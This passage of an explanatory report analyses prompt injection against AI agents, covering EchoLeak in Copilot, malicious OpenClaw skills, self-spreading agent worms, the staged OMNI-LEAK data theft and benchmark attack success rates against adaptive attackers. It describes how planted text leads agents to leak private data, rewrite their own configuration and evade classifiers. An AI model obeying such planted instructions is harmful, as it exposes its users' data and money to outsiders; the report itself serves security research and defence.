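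The attacker could reach only what was in Copilot's context when it answered, which included the chat history and whatever Copilot had retrieved for the question, but not the entire mailbox. But the attacker did not need to know what was there, because the model could pick out the most sensitive part. Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges that uses a more privileged one to reach protected resources, which is Hardy's confused deputy again.

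Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published it on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft changed Copilot to strip certain links and embedded images from incoming outside content. They add that Microsoft reportedly introduced options to limit Copilot's use of outside messages, though this could make Copilot miss relevant information. The first change leaves fewer ways to send data out, and the second reduces the untrusted content Copilot uses. According to Microsoft's notice, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the company has fully mitigated the flaw and users need to do nothing.

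Microsoft's notice lists EchoLeak as not exploited, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Microsoft runs the service and is best placed to know, but it also has an interest in saying that no harm occurred. No abuse has been reported. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection being "weaponized" to extract data from a production AI system, but they mean the researchers' demonstration.

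The official record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The scores differ partly because Microsoft counted the harm as crossing from one security authority into another, while the database did not. Hardy's compiler crossed the same kind of boundary when it overwrote the billing records.

In June 2026, after the fix, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) announced another Copilot flaw that let an outsider obtain information through injected commands. The flaw's short description closely resembles EchoLeak's, but it does not establish that the attack also began with an email.

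### How companies set up their agents

Copilot's designers had built several safeguards around it, but many companies now set up their own agents with fewer. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, spent six months testing agents ranging from simple coding tools to assistants that run all day. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* (2026) describes four failures that the team typically found in agents it could exploit.

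The most common problem was a lack of control over who could use the agent. The team found several agents that held one employee's credentials but accepted requests from anyone authorised to use the internal network. An attacker with network access can send such an agent requests directly, without planting a document. This is a simple case of the confused deputy problem, and NVIDIA recommends limiting the agent's permissions to those of the person making the request.

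The second failure was giving agents tools that can run arbitrary code. Developers often provide a command shell because it saves them from building a separate tool for every function. But a shell lets an agent do much more than any single task requires. Removing the shell may not be enough, because an agent that can write files may be able to change one that another program later executes.

Many agents could also make unrestricted outgoing network connections, which is the third part of the trifecta. Where these connections were limited, the red team had to do everything through the agent itself, which made the attacks slower and less reliable.

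The fourth failure was leaving passwords and access keys where the agent could read them. The team sometimes obtained them through the chat window even when network limits blocked other ways to send data out. A stolen key is worse than a single hijacked session because the attacker can use it elsewhere, without the agent, until someone revokes it.

The companies' most common countermeasure was to instruct the model to avoid risky behaviour, which NVIDIA found unreliable. Its findings show that an attacker often needs no new technique when an agent has more access than its work requires. They cover only agents that the team managed to exploit, so they don't show how common the four failures are overall.

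### What personal agents can reach

Consumers now face similar choices. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced Dots, agents that keep working in the background. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reported that they could use more than 4,000 apps at launch. By December, they could use more than 10,000 plugins, including Gmail, Google Drive and Slack, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers*. OpenAI also plans to give Dots their own email addresses, which would give outsiders another way to send them messages.

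Meta's competing agent, Muse, connects to email, calendars and shopping apps. Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent* also lists Google Workspace and Apple Health, and reports that Muse can build its own connection to any service with a public programming interface, so its reach extends beyond any fixed list of apps. According to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), Muse connects automatically to Facebook, Instagram and Threads if the user keeps those accounts in the same account centre.

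| | Dots | Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Connected email, files and chats; past ChatGPT and Codex conversations | Connected email, calendar and health data; what the user can see on Meta's apps |
| Untrusted content | Incoming messages, shared files and web pages | Incoming messages, web pages and other people's posts |
| Ways to act or send data out | Connected apps, a browser, purchases for some US users, and the user's own computer if connected | Email, purchases, a browser and connections to other services |
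| Some of the limits | Background research can only read from apps; users can set rules for other actions | Users can make email read-only; every purchase needs approval |

Both products can therefore combine all three parts of the trifecta, depending on the user's choices. The companies' limits address some of the risk. When a Dot looks for useful work in the background, it cannot send messages, change content in apps or control a browser, but a false fact it picks up at that stage could still shape an action it proposes later. One early tester's Dot noticed a missing invoice, prepared it and sent it once the tester approved. The same initiative would be harmful if the Dot had found a forged bill and proposed paying it.

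Both agents can also use saved passwords without passing them to the model. This deals with the last of NVIDIA's four failures, since an attacker cannot extract a password that the model never receives. It does not solve Hardy's problem, because the agent can still act through the account once it has signed in.

### Why people grant broad access

Broad access makes these agents useful. Vishal Shah, Meta's vice-president of AI products, told Engadget that people have to get more comfortable giving Muse access for it to be as helpful as possible. The security expert Hed Kovetz said in CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* that he would love an agent to handle his email and pay his bills, but he does not trust Muse, Dots or the other commercial agents with that information.

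To grant narrow permissions, users have to predict what a task will need. An assistant that can read only invoices cannot find the email in which the supplier agreed to a discount, so the office manager has to look it up or grant more access. Users notice a missing permission immediately, while an unnecessary one seems harmless until an attacker uses it. Hardy's team similarly chose broad access when it gave the compiler a whole directory, although the statistics needed only one file.

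Frequent requests for approval also take up attention. Engadget's *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse* found that Muse asks before some actions by default, and suggested that cautious users make it always ask, then change this later if it causes too much friction. The UT Austin lecture warns that people who see many requests start to click through them.

People also tend to connect services one at a time, each for a good reason, but the danger comes from the combination. A user might connect email to get summaries and, a month later, add a browser to compare insurance prices. Together, the two may allow a deceived agent to send private messages to a stranger's website, even though neither decision looks like permission to do so.

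Some users limit the potential damage by restricting what their agent can access. Engadget's reviewer connected Muse to Spotify and OpenTable, where a mistake would mean a bad playlist or a reservation at the wrong restaurant. Others reportedly give their agent a separate Gmail account, so it can read the messages they forward but not years of private correspondence. However, they have to decide which messages to forward.

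## What changes as the number of agents grows?

Limiting one agent's permissions limits the harm a single deception can do. But companies now run millions of agents, and an attack that succeeds rarely enough to reassure one user can still have many victims. As the number of agents grows, more of them may read the same poisoned page. The number also matters because agents share components, send each other messages and react similarly to the same news.

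### Exposure

An attacker who plants text on a web page does not have to deceive any particular agent. If each agent that reads the page has a probability *p* of falling for it, and the outcomes are independent, then all *n* agents resist with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one attempt succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

GPT-5.2 followed planted orders in AgentDojo 0.2% of the time, which looks close to immunity in a benchmark. If each agent independently has a 0.2% chance of following a planted order, the chance that at least one does is 18% for 100 agents, 86% for 1,000 and more than 99.99% for 5,000.

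As an illustration, suppose that 10 million agents are in use, that 1% of them read a poisoned page, and that the page deceives 0.2% of those:

10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.002 = 200 compromised agents

The 0.2% is the AgentDojo rate and the 10 million is close to a reported figure, but the 1% is only a guess. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half. The number of accounts overstates the number of active agents, because only around 25% of users engage with Muse daily, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*. Counting only those users would reduce the 200 to 50. Meta is building capacity for more than a billion users, and the original assumptions would give 20,000 at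 that size.

The 1% is the weakest assumption. It means 100,000 agents read one page, but a page an attacker has just created will normally have almost no readers. The attacker would do better to write on a page that already has many readers, such as a popular product's reviews, or to email many users directly. Exposure therefore depends on the attacker's reach as well as the number of agents, and the harm depends on what each compromised agent can access.

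Whether agents fail independently also matters, though it doesn't change the average number of failures. If 100,000 agents each have an independent 0.2% chance of failing, the number that fail will almost always be between about 160 and 240. If the agents are so alike that they all fail or all resist, the average is still 200, but there is a 99.8% chance that none fail and a 0.2% chance that all 100,000 do. Real populations are somewhere between these extremes. A company can prepare for a small, steady number of compromised accounts, but a rare failure of every agent at once is much harder to handle.

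### Shared models and add-ons

Agents are most likely to fail together when they run on the same model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls correlated errors caused by a lack of diversity "monoculture collapse". It advises operators to check whether their agents share a base model, fine-tuning data or system prompts. Using models from several companies may add less diversity than it appears to. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance. That evidence concerns ordinary mistakes, however, and models that make the same mistakes won't necessarily be vulnerable to the same attack.

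Agents that run on different models can still share an add-on. The open-source assistant OpenClaw gains new abilities from skills, packages of instructions and code that people publish on a marketplace called ClawHub. In early 2026, the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills on the marketplace and found 341 malicious ones (12%), 335 of which appeared to come from a single campaign (*ClawHavoc 341 malicious ClawedBot skills found by the bot they were targeting*, 2026). By 16 February, Koi's count of malicious skills had more than doubled to 824, though their share had fallen to less than 8% as the marketplace grew to more than 10,700 skills.

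Most of these skills looked like ordinary tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers and video summarisers, and 29 had names similar to that of ClawHub's own software. Users who followed the documentation first installed another program, which was malware. On Apple computers, it stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The main campaign therefore deceived people at least as much as agents. A few skills needed no extra installation. Two contained working market-search code with a hidden command that gave the attacker remote control, and one posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's stored credentials to an outside address.

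Koi gives no figures for how many people installed the malicious skills, so its counts do not measure the damage. Koi also sells protection against this kind of software, but other security companies found the same problem. Unit 42 reports that Bitdefender found malicious payloads in about 17% of the skills it analysed from the platform's first weeks, and that Trend Micro confirmed skills distributing the same Apple malware.

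A poisoned page has to deceive each agent that reads it, while a malicious skill keeps its access once someone has installed it. Unit 42 explains that OpenClaw does not isolate a skill's code from the agent's authority, so installing a malicious skill can give an attacker complete control of the agent's identity. Choosing a model that resists manipulation does not help when the harm is in the skill's code.

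### When one agent's output is another's input

Messages between agents can carry poisoned data further than the attacker sent it. If the office assistant copies text from a poisoned email into an order, the supplier's agent may read that text next. Software that copies itself onward in this way without human help is called a worm. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), which mainly studies agents that go wrong without an attacker, points out that a worm spreads only if the agent that receives the message also acts on it.

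Suppose that a compromised agent messages *k* others before someone cleans it up, and that each message succeeds with probability *p*. The average number of agents it compromises is

R = k × p

If each compromised agent messages 20 others and 2% of the messages succeed, it compromises an average of 0.4 more agents (R = 0.4), and the spread dies out after about 0.7 additional victims on average. At a 10% success rate, R is 2, so the number of new victims doubles each round and the total passes 2,000 after ten rounds. The outbreak grows when R is above 1, which here means a success rate above 5%. A small improvement near that threshold, such as reducing the success rate from 6% to 4%, would turn a growing outbreak into a shrinking one.

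This calculation is a simplification. Even with an R of 2, a worm that starts from one agent has about an 18% chance of dying out. Growth also slows once many contacts are already compromised. But an uneven network can favour the attacker. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) summarises earlier research on computer viruses, which found that an infection persists only above a threshold set by the contact and cure rates. That threshold falls towards zero in networks where a few members have very many connections. An agent that answers all of a large company's customer email could be such a member.

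Morris II, demonstrated in 2024, was an early worm that targeted assistants based on language models. Its creators planted a self-copying prompt in an email, and each assistant that processed the email leaked data and forwarded the prompt to the next. The demonstration used simplified assistants in a test environment. *Prompt Infection*, from the same year, showed that instructions can also pass directly between the models in a multi-agent system, according to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026).

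*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) ran a more realistic test by releasing a worm among unmodified copies of OpenClaw on an isolated network. The worm got an agent to write the attacker's instructions into its own configuration file, which OpenClaw loads at the start of every session. A trial counted as a success only if the instructions stayed in the file, ran after a restart and went out again in the agent's later messages. Across five models and 2,250 trials, 63% succeeded, with up to three attempts per trial. The rate ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5. Malicious skills were the most effective route at 82%, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages.

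The researchers also followed 90 chains of infection for up to five steps. Chains that passed on a skill lasted 4.8 steps on average and those that passed on a web link lasted 4.1, because the harmful content stayed the same. Chains of direct messages lasted 3.0, because each model reworded the instructions and they gradually became vaguer.

Zhang and colleagues then projected how the worm would spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents if each agent met five others per round and people cleaned up 5% of the infected agents per round. With any of the five models, the infected share would settle at 95 to 97%. The five contacts per round are an assumption, and the tests left out the ordinary traffic and human readers that a real group chat would have.

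### OMNI-LEAK: one record, several agents

Poisoned data can pass from agent to agent without copying itself. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, February 2026) tested a design common in companies, in which a central agent, the orchestrator, divides a request among specialised agents. One of these answered questions from a staff database, and another sent emails. The database had a public table and a private one containing social security numbers. When handling a request from a user without access to the private table, the database agent could not read it or learn that it existed.

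The attacker had no such right but could write in a text field of the public table. The attack worked in stages:

1. An employee with access to the private table asks an ordinary question, such as which department a colleague works in.
2. The database agent reads the poisoned field while looking up the answer, and retrieves the private numbers as well.
3. Its reply leads the orchestrator to request an email to the attacker.
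4. The email agent sends the numbers.

The access rules worked as designed throughout, because the employee was entitled to the data. This is Hardy's confused deputy problem, except that the authority and the mistake are spread over several agents.

Naik and colleagues wrote ten attacks, each in one version that used the layout of the database and one that did not. They ran each version with five questions and three database sizes, repeating every combination ten times, for 3,000 runs per model. An attack counted as successful only if the right numbers reached the right address. The table shows the average number of questions per successful attack, with ranges across the three database sizes.

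| Model used for every agent | Attacker knows the layout | Attacker does not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | One success in 1,500 runs | No success |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No success | No success |

These models date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The averages also cover all ten attacks, and a real attacker could use the most effective one. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, attacks phrased as compliance rules needed only 4 to 10 questions when the attacker knew the layout.

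When a system mixes models, the agent that reads outside material first seems to need the most resistance to attack, because a resistant orchestrator cannot make up for a vulnerable agent that reads the material before it. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini ran the other agents, one question in 6 to 16 led to a leak, although Claude Sonnet 4 had resisted every attack when it filled all the roles. GPT-4.1 mini had paraphrased the attacker's text, so the version that reached the orchestrator no longer looked suspicious. With the roles reversed, the attack failed completely in four of six settings and rarely succeeded in the other two.

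Adding agents did not always increase leaks. When Naik and colleagues added agents for reports and calendars, the attack became slightly easier with GPT-4.1 mini but much harder with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4 was not immune to every variant of the attack. It failed about once in 78 to 500 questions in a smaller system without an email agent, where the attack copied the private data into the public table. Naik and colleagues hypothesize that Claude's training had taught it to distrust suspicious email addresses.

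They also warn that low rates can mislead, because a rate of 1 in 500 could leak data within five days at a company of 100 people. That follows if each person asks one question a day that makes the system read the poisoned record. If the attempts are independent, the exposure formula gives a 63% chance of a leak by the fifth day and a 95% chance by about day 15.

### Sensible agents, harmful crowds

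Many agents together can also cause harm without any of them exceeding its task. Suppose that someone publishes a false report that the paper supplier is close to bankruptcy. Hundreds of customers' assistants read it and move their orders elsewhere, as a cautious buyer might. The supplier runs short of cash, news of the lost orders leads more assistants to do the same, and the supplier fails.

*AI Agent Traps*, a March 2026 paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, includes this kind of attack in a wider catalogue. It defines a trap as content designed to misdirect or exploit an agent that encounters it, and sorts traps into six categories by what they target.

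| Category | Target | Main evidence cited |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | What the agent perceives | Direct tests: hidden text on web pages changed 15–29% of summaries, depending on the model |
| Semantic manipulation | Its reasoning | Many experiments on biased wording, but few attacks on working agents |
| Cognitive state | Its memory and learning | Direct tests of poisoned documents and memories, some with success rates above 80% |
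| Behavioural control | Its actions | Direct tests of data theft, and the EchoLeak flaw in Copilot |
| Systemic | The behaviour of many agents together | Economic theory, past market failures and a few simulations |
| Human-in-the-loop | The person supervising the agent | One incident report and arguments about human biases |

The argument about systemic traps is that agents with similar models, training data and goals will probably respond to the same signal in the same way at the same time. Behaviour that is harmless in one agent can then be harmful when the whole population does it, just as a shortcut becomes congested when ten thousand drivers take it. An attacker who can predict the agents' response only has to publish the signal to trigger it.

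The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Franklin and colleagues cite the 2010 "flash crash" as an example of a sudden cascade, in which a large automated sell order set off rapid trading among other algorithms and prices collapsed. For collusion, they cite pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high without communicating. In other research, fake drivers in a navigation app created traffic jams. These cases show that automated systems can fail together, but none involved language models, which may react more slowly and less uniformly than trading algorithms.

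Some of the evidence involves language models. In one simulation, a manipulated image placed in one agent's memory spread through one-on-one conversations to almost the whole population. In another study, several fake agents pushed a group of real ones towards a wrong answer. The paper also describes a systemic attack that it calls more hypothetical, in which harmless-looking fragments from different sources combine into a harmful instruction.

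In a post quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*, Matija Franklin wrote that the attacks "aren't theoretical" and that every type has documented proof-of-concept attacks, but the paper describes systemic and human-in-the-loop traps as more theoretical than the others. Both statements can be true if one demonstration is enough for a whole category. However, showing that an image can spread is little evidence of whether a false headline could make thousands of shopping or trading agents act together.

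A false headline could influence some of the trading agents proposed in research. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* examined 15 academic schemes for trading with language models and found that 14 of them read news. It compares the risk to the 2013 hack of the Associated Press, when a false report of explosions at the White House briefly sent share prices down. How far prices would move today depends on how much money such agents control and how similarly they react, which neither the survey of schemes nor the comparison measures.

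### Could a large population be easier to protect?

Having many agents can also help the defender if they use different models, because one attack may then fail against most of them. Suppose the worm with an R of 2 works only on a model that a quarter of the agents use. Only 5 of every 20 messages then reach a vulnerable agent, so R falls to 0.5 and the outbreak dies out.

Model diversity protects less when attacks transfer between models. For web agents, *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found that planted instructions that worked on GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for those that worked on DeepSeek-R1, a less robust model. If the success rate on the other three quarters of the agents falls in proportion, R is about 1.7 with the higher figure and 1.1 with the lower one. Diversity would slow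 the worm in both cases without stopping it, and would slow it less if the attacker developed the attack on the more robust model.

*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measures the diversity of a group of models by finding the fewest different attacks that together break a chosen share of them, then dividing that number by the size of the group. For a group of 20, the score is 0.05 if one attack is enough and 0.5 if it takes ten.

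The researchers first applied the measure to small programs that recognise handwritten digits. Groups with varied designs needed more attacks than groups with a single design. The researchers then trained 20 varied programs on labels produced by one "teacher" model. After this training, it took fewer attacks to break 85% of the group. Attacks on individual programs succeeded about as often as before, so testing the programs one at a time would not have revealed the change. They also report lower scores for groups of language models after training on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 or a Claude Opus model. Many developers train on the outputs of a few leading models, which may be reducing the diversity that would protect their models.

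Running agents on different software also gives some protection. The OpenClaw worm did not work on HERMES until the researchers adapted it. It then succeeded in 57% of trials with MiniMax-M2.5, compared with 91% for the same route on OpenClaw. But *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* describes a worm that spreads between different frameworks without human help, so an attacker may only have to do the extra work once.

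A large number of agents helps the attacker, but it also makes early detection easier. If 100,000 agents read a poisoned page and only 0.1% of them flag it, the provider receives about 100 warnings. Blocking the page after one day of a ten-day campaign could reduce the number of victims from 200 to around 20. This only works if the warnings reach someone who can act for everyone, because a warning in one user's chat window doesn't protect other users. It also works poorly against an attack on a single firm. Only the office manager's assistant will see the altered invoice, and the false account number gives it little reason to raise an alarm.

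In the AgentWorm projection, the worm would settle at 37 to 58% of the population, depending on the model, even if people cleaned up half of the infected agents in every round. Zhang and colleagues conclude that cleanup alone cannot prevent a large outbreak. However, their formula implies that cleaning up about 76% per round would end the outbreak at the average success rate, and 50% was enough to end it with one contact per round instead of five. The projection also assumes that a cleaned agent can be infected again immediately, so a fix that makes the agent immune would change the result.

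Such fixes exist, but they only help agents that use them. Running OpenClaw's tools in a disposable container stopped the worm in every test, because changes to the real configuration file never took effect. Blocking shell commands stopped the harmful payload, but the agents still passed the worm on almost as often as before, so their owners might not have noticed anything. The researchers examined 50 configurations that users had published on GitHub, from current or earlier installations, and none had the container turned on. Published files may not represent all users, but a safe setting that people have to find for themselves won't protect all agents.

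A company that runs its agents centrally can act faster, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. Meta could presumably block a malicious page for every Muse at once, while OpenClaw's developers cannot force an update on other people's computers. But a mistake in a centrally managed filter also affects every agent.

Meta's plans would also increase contact between agents. Zuckerberg told investors that the company wants to build a "Muse network" that would become more valuable as more people and businesses join, and Cadena 3's *Muse de Meta supera los 10 millones de usuarios* reports that users' agents would work together. Each new connection would give a worm another agent to reach, so the agents would have to become more resistant just to keep R below 1.

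## How well do current models resist manipulation?

The best current models ignore nearly all of the planted instructions that researchers have already collected, but they do much worse against an attacker who has practised on the same tasks. Most of the evidence comes from system cards, which developers publish with a new model to describe its tests and risks. In 2026, published success rates for attacks on Claude Opus 5 ranged from 0% to 91%, depending on the test.

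### How developers build resistance

Developers train models to resist planted instructions by exposing them to attacks. According to SecurityWeek, Google DeepMind did this for Gemini 2.5 in 2025 by continuously looking for new attacks and fine-tuning the model not to respond to them. The model learns from attacks that somebody has already found, so developers have to keep looking for new ones. Google DeepMind (2025) presented this training as one of several layers of defense, alongside checks on the model's inputs and outputs and limits in the surrounding system.

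Training can also have side effects. In November 2026, OpenAI suspected that resistance training had caused an unwanted behaviour.

The second layer consists of classifiers, smaller programs that look for signs of an attack. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes classifiers that scan web pages, emails and files before the model plans its next step. Anthropic uses "probes" that inspect each tool result and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. Its "auto mode" adds another classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

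Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both checks independently. If each check missed 10% of attacks and the misses were unrelated, only 1% would get past both. But an attack that looks like ordinary work could get past both checks for the same reason, which would make the combined protection much weaker.

### What a success rate depends on

An attack success rate means little unless you know the task, the number of attempts, whether the attacker could revise the attack, and which safeguards were on. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the rate varied widely with the task and the number of attempts. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts to manipulate it failed, according to VentureBeat. When it operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards. When the attacker had up to 200 attempts, at least one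 succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

The last two percentages are exactly what 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14 would give. Anthropic's later tests of graphical interfaces used 14 scenarios and 200 attempts for each, so the February test was probably of the same kind. If so, the 78.6% is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, and the later cards offer a reasonable comparison:

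| Model | Month of the card | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 17.8% | 78.6% (probably 11 of 14) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July | 7.14% | 7 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |

All of these rates were measured without safeguards against injection and with "thinking" on, meaning the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. The improvement is large, but the attacker in the later tests had trained against earlier Claude models, so part of the decline may reflect attacks that were poorly suited to the newer ones.

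### The Gray Swan benchmark

The figure most often quoted for Opus 5 comes from a different test, a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the UK's AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several developers. The benchmark is based on the results of Gray Swan's public competitions, in which people try to manipulate AI agents. The attacks are meant to make an agent do something irreversible, such as leak private data, delete files or send money.

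The version in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July, had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0%. For its predecessor, Opus 4.8, the rates were 0.5% and 5.5%. The 0.2% rate isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 17.8% from February, because the February figure covers only graphical interfaces and the July figure also covers coding and other tools.

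Other developers' models did worse than Claude. The best of them, Meta's Muse Spark, followed the planted order within 15 attempts in 16.5% of cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed it in 3.1% of single attempts, and within 15 attempts in 20.0% of cases. Anthropic published the comparison, but the conditions did not obviously favour its own models. Claude ran without additional safeguards, while Gray Swan tested the other models through their public services, which may have included additional safeguards.

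By September, Gray Swan had expanded the benchmark to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives an attack success rate against that model of 0.1% with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. The most resistant model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

Opus 5 did worse on the expanded benchmark than it had in July. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.2% to 0.4% on a single attempt and from 2.0% to 4.8% within 15 attempts. The expanded benchmark had new attacks and scenarios, and some requests now went to an older model, as they do in Anthropic's products. A score is therefore meaningful only together with the version of the test.

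Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, followed planted instructions in 0.7% of cases in the company's own tests, according to Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*. The article does not specify how many attempts that rate covers. If it is the rate for one attempt and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 15 times would succeed at least once about 10% of the time. If it already covers many attempts, Argon is much more resistant. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's safety report, Mowshowitz calls the model's resistance to injection "world class" but complains that he often could not tell what the report's scores meant.

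### Why the average hides the weak spots

If each attempt against Opus 5 had an independent 0.2% chance of success, the formula for exposure across many agents would give about a 3% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts (1 − 0.998¹⁵). The July figure was lower, at 2.0%. Rounding does not explain the difference, because even a rate of 0.15%, the lowest that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%.

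The gap between predicted and measured attack success is wider for models that fail more often. If attempts were independent, GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.1% failure rate per attempt would give attackers a 38% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts, but the benchmark's measured rate was 20.0%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, a single strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. The same calculation gives a 99% chance of success within 100 attempts, but the reported rate was 63%.

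This is likely because successful attacks cluster in a few scenarios. Suppose that Opus 5 resisted every attack in 27 of the 28 scenarios, but each attempt in the remaining one succeeded 5.6% of the time. The average attack success rate across all 28 would be 0.2% for a single attempt and 2.1% within 15, close to the published results. By 100 attempts, the average would level off near 3.6%, compared with 18% if all the scenarios were equally risky.

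Other patterns would also fit, but the July test of graphical interfaces shows directly that successful attacks cluster. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, all in the same scenario, where the success rate was 7.5% per attempt. Fable 5.1's results on the expanded benchmark also varied with the type of work. When attackers had up to 15 attempts, they succeeded 4.1% of the time through a graphical interface, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% with other tools.

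The average can therefore overstate or understate a user's risk. An agent may be safer than 0.2% suggests if its work resembles none of the weak scenarios, but it is at much greater risk if it does the vulnerable task every day. Users usually can't tell which applies, because the cards describe the scenarios only in general terms.

### When the attacker practises

In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security, because a model may resist familiar attacks and still fail against new ones. It cites *The attacker moves second* (Nasr et al., 2025), which found that stronger adaptive attacks get past published defences against prompt injection.

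Anthropic therefore also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves through trial and error and human advice. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against newer models on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. For the September card, Gray Swan added a stronger version that had trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

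The table shows how Opus 5 did across Anthropic's tests. All the figures are shares of single attempts, with thinking on.

| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Without injection safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, July | 0.2% | Not reported |
| Gray Swan benchmark, September | 0.4% | Not reported |
| Browser tasks, July | 3.70% | 0% (auto mode) |
| Coding with Shade, July | 0.56% | 0.18% (probes) |
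| Coding with Shade, September | 2.68% | 0.39% (probes) |
| Coding with the stronger Shade, September | 90.93% | 18.21% (probes) |

In the last row, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios, even with the probes on. Anthropic considers this test very permissive because the attacker trained on the same scenarios used to test it. The company still plans to make the stronger Shade attacker its main coding test.

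The increase from 0.56% to 2.68% has a different cause. A safeguard against users who misuse the model seems to have made the product easier for outsiders to manipulate. The safeguard is a classifier in Anthropic's products that redirects requests that look like dangerous cybersecurity work to an older model, Opus 4.8. The September tests included this fallback for the first time, and Opus 4.8 gave 57% of the valid responses in the coding test of Opus 5. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, which never triggered the fallback in that test, succeeded at almost the same rate in both months (0.31% and 0.3%).

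The effect was even larger for Fable 5.1. The stronger Shade succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against it, but every success came from a response by the fallback model rather than from any of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is encouraging, but it does not prove that Fable 5.1 could have resisted the requests it did not answer, because the classifier had already removed those that looked most like cyberattacks. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

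Without safeguards, the stronger attacker had its lowest success rate against Sonnet 5, at 19.47%. Sonnet 5 was released before Opus 5, so a newer or more capable model is not always harder to manipulate. The probes removed about 80% of the successful attacks on Opus 5 but only about 19% of those on Sonnet 5, which lowered the success rate against Sonnet 5 to 15.76%. This may be because the attacks that get past a resistant model are also the ones that look least like instructions, so the probes miss them too. If so, the model and the probes share a weakness, and multiplying their separate failure rates would overstate their combined protection.

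### Is prompt injection close to solved?

In some settings, current models appear to resist manipulation well when safeguards are on. In the July browser test, professional testers' attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 of 129 scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode. Mythos 5 did much worse without safeguards, following the planted instructions in 29.7% of attempts, but auto mode reduced its rate to zero as well. In September, auto mode stopped every attack on Fable 5.1 in 110 scenarios. Fable 5 was the only model attacked successfully under auto mode, and this happened after a fallback to Opus 4.8.

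Some attacks could still succeed, however, even though none did in this sample. If attacks could succeed in 2% of all similar browser scenarios, a sample of 129 would contain none of those scenarios about 7% of the time. In the September test, the testers also reused attacks they had developed against Claude Opus 4.7 instead of tailoring them to the newer models, which made them less likely to succeed. The test counted only successful attacks, so it does not show how often auto mode would block legitimate actions.

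Anthropic gives two reasons why its adaptive tests may exaggerate the danger. Real attackers usually do not know how their target has set up the agent, and repeated attempts raise their chance of being caught. Both points are reasonable for an agent built for a company's internal use, but weaker for a consumer product, because an attacker can open an account and practise on a copy without alerting the eventual victim. The attacker can then use the first successful attack on many users at once.

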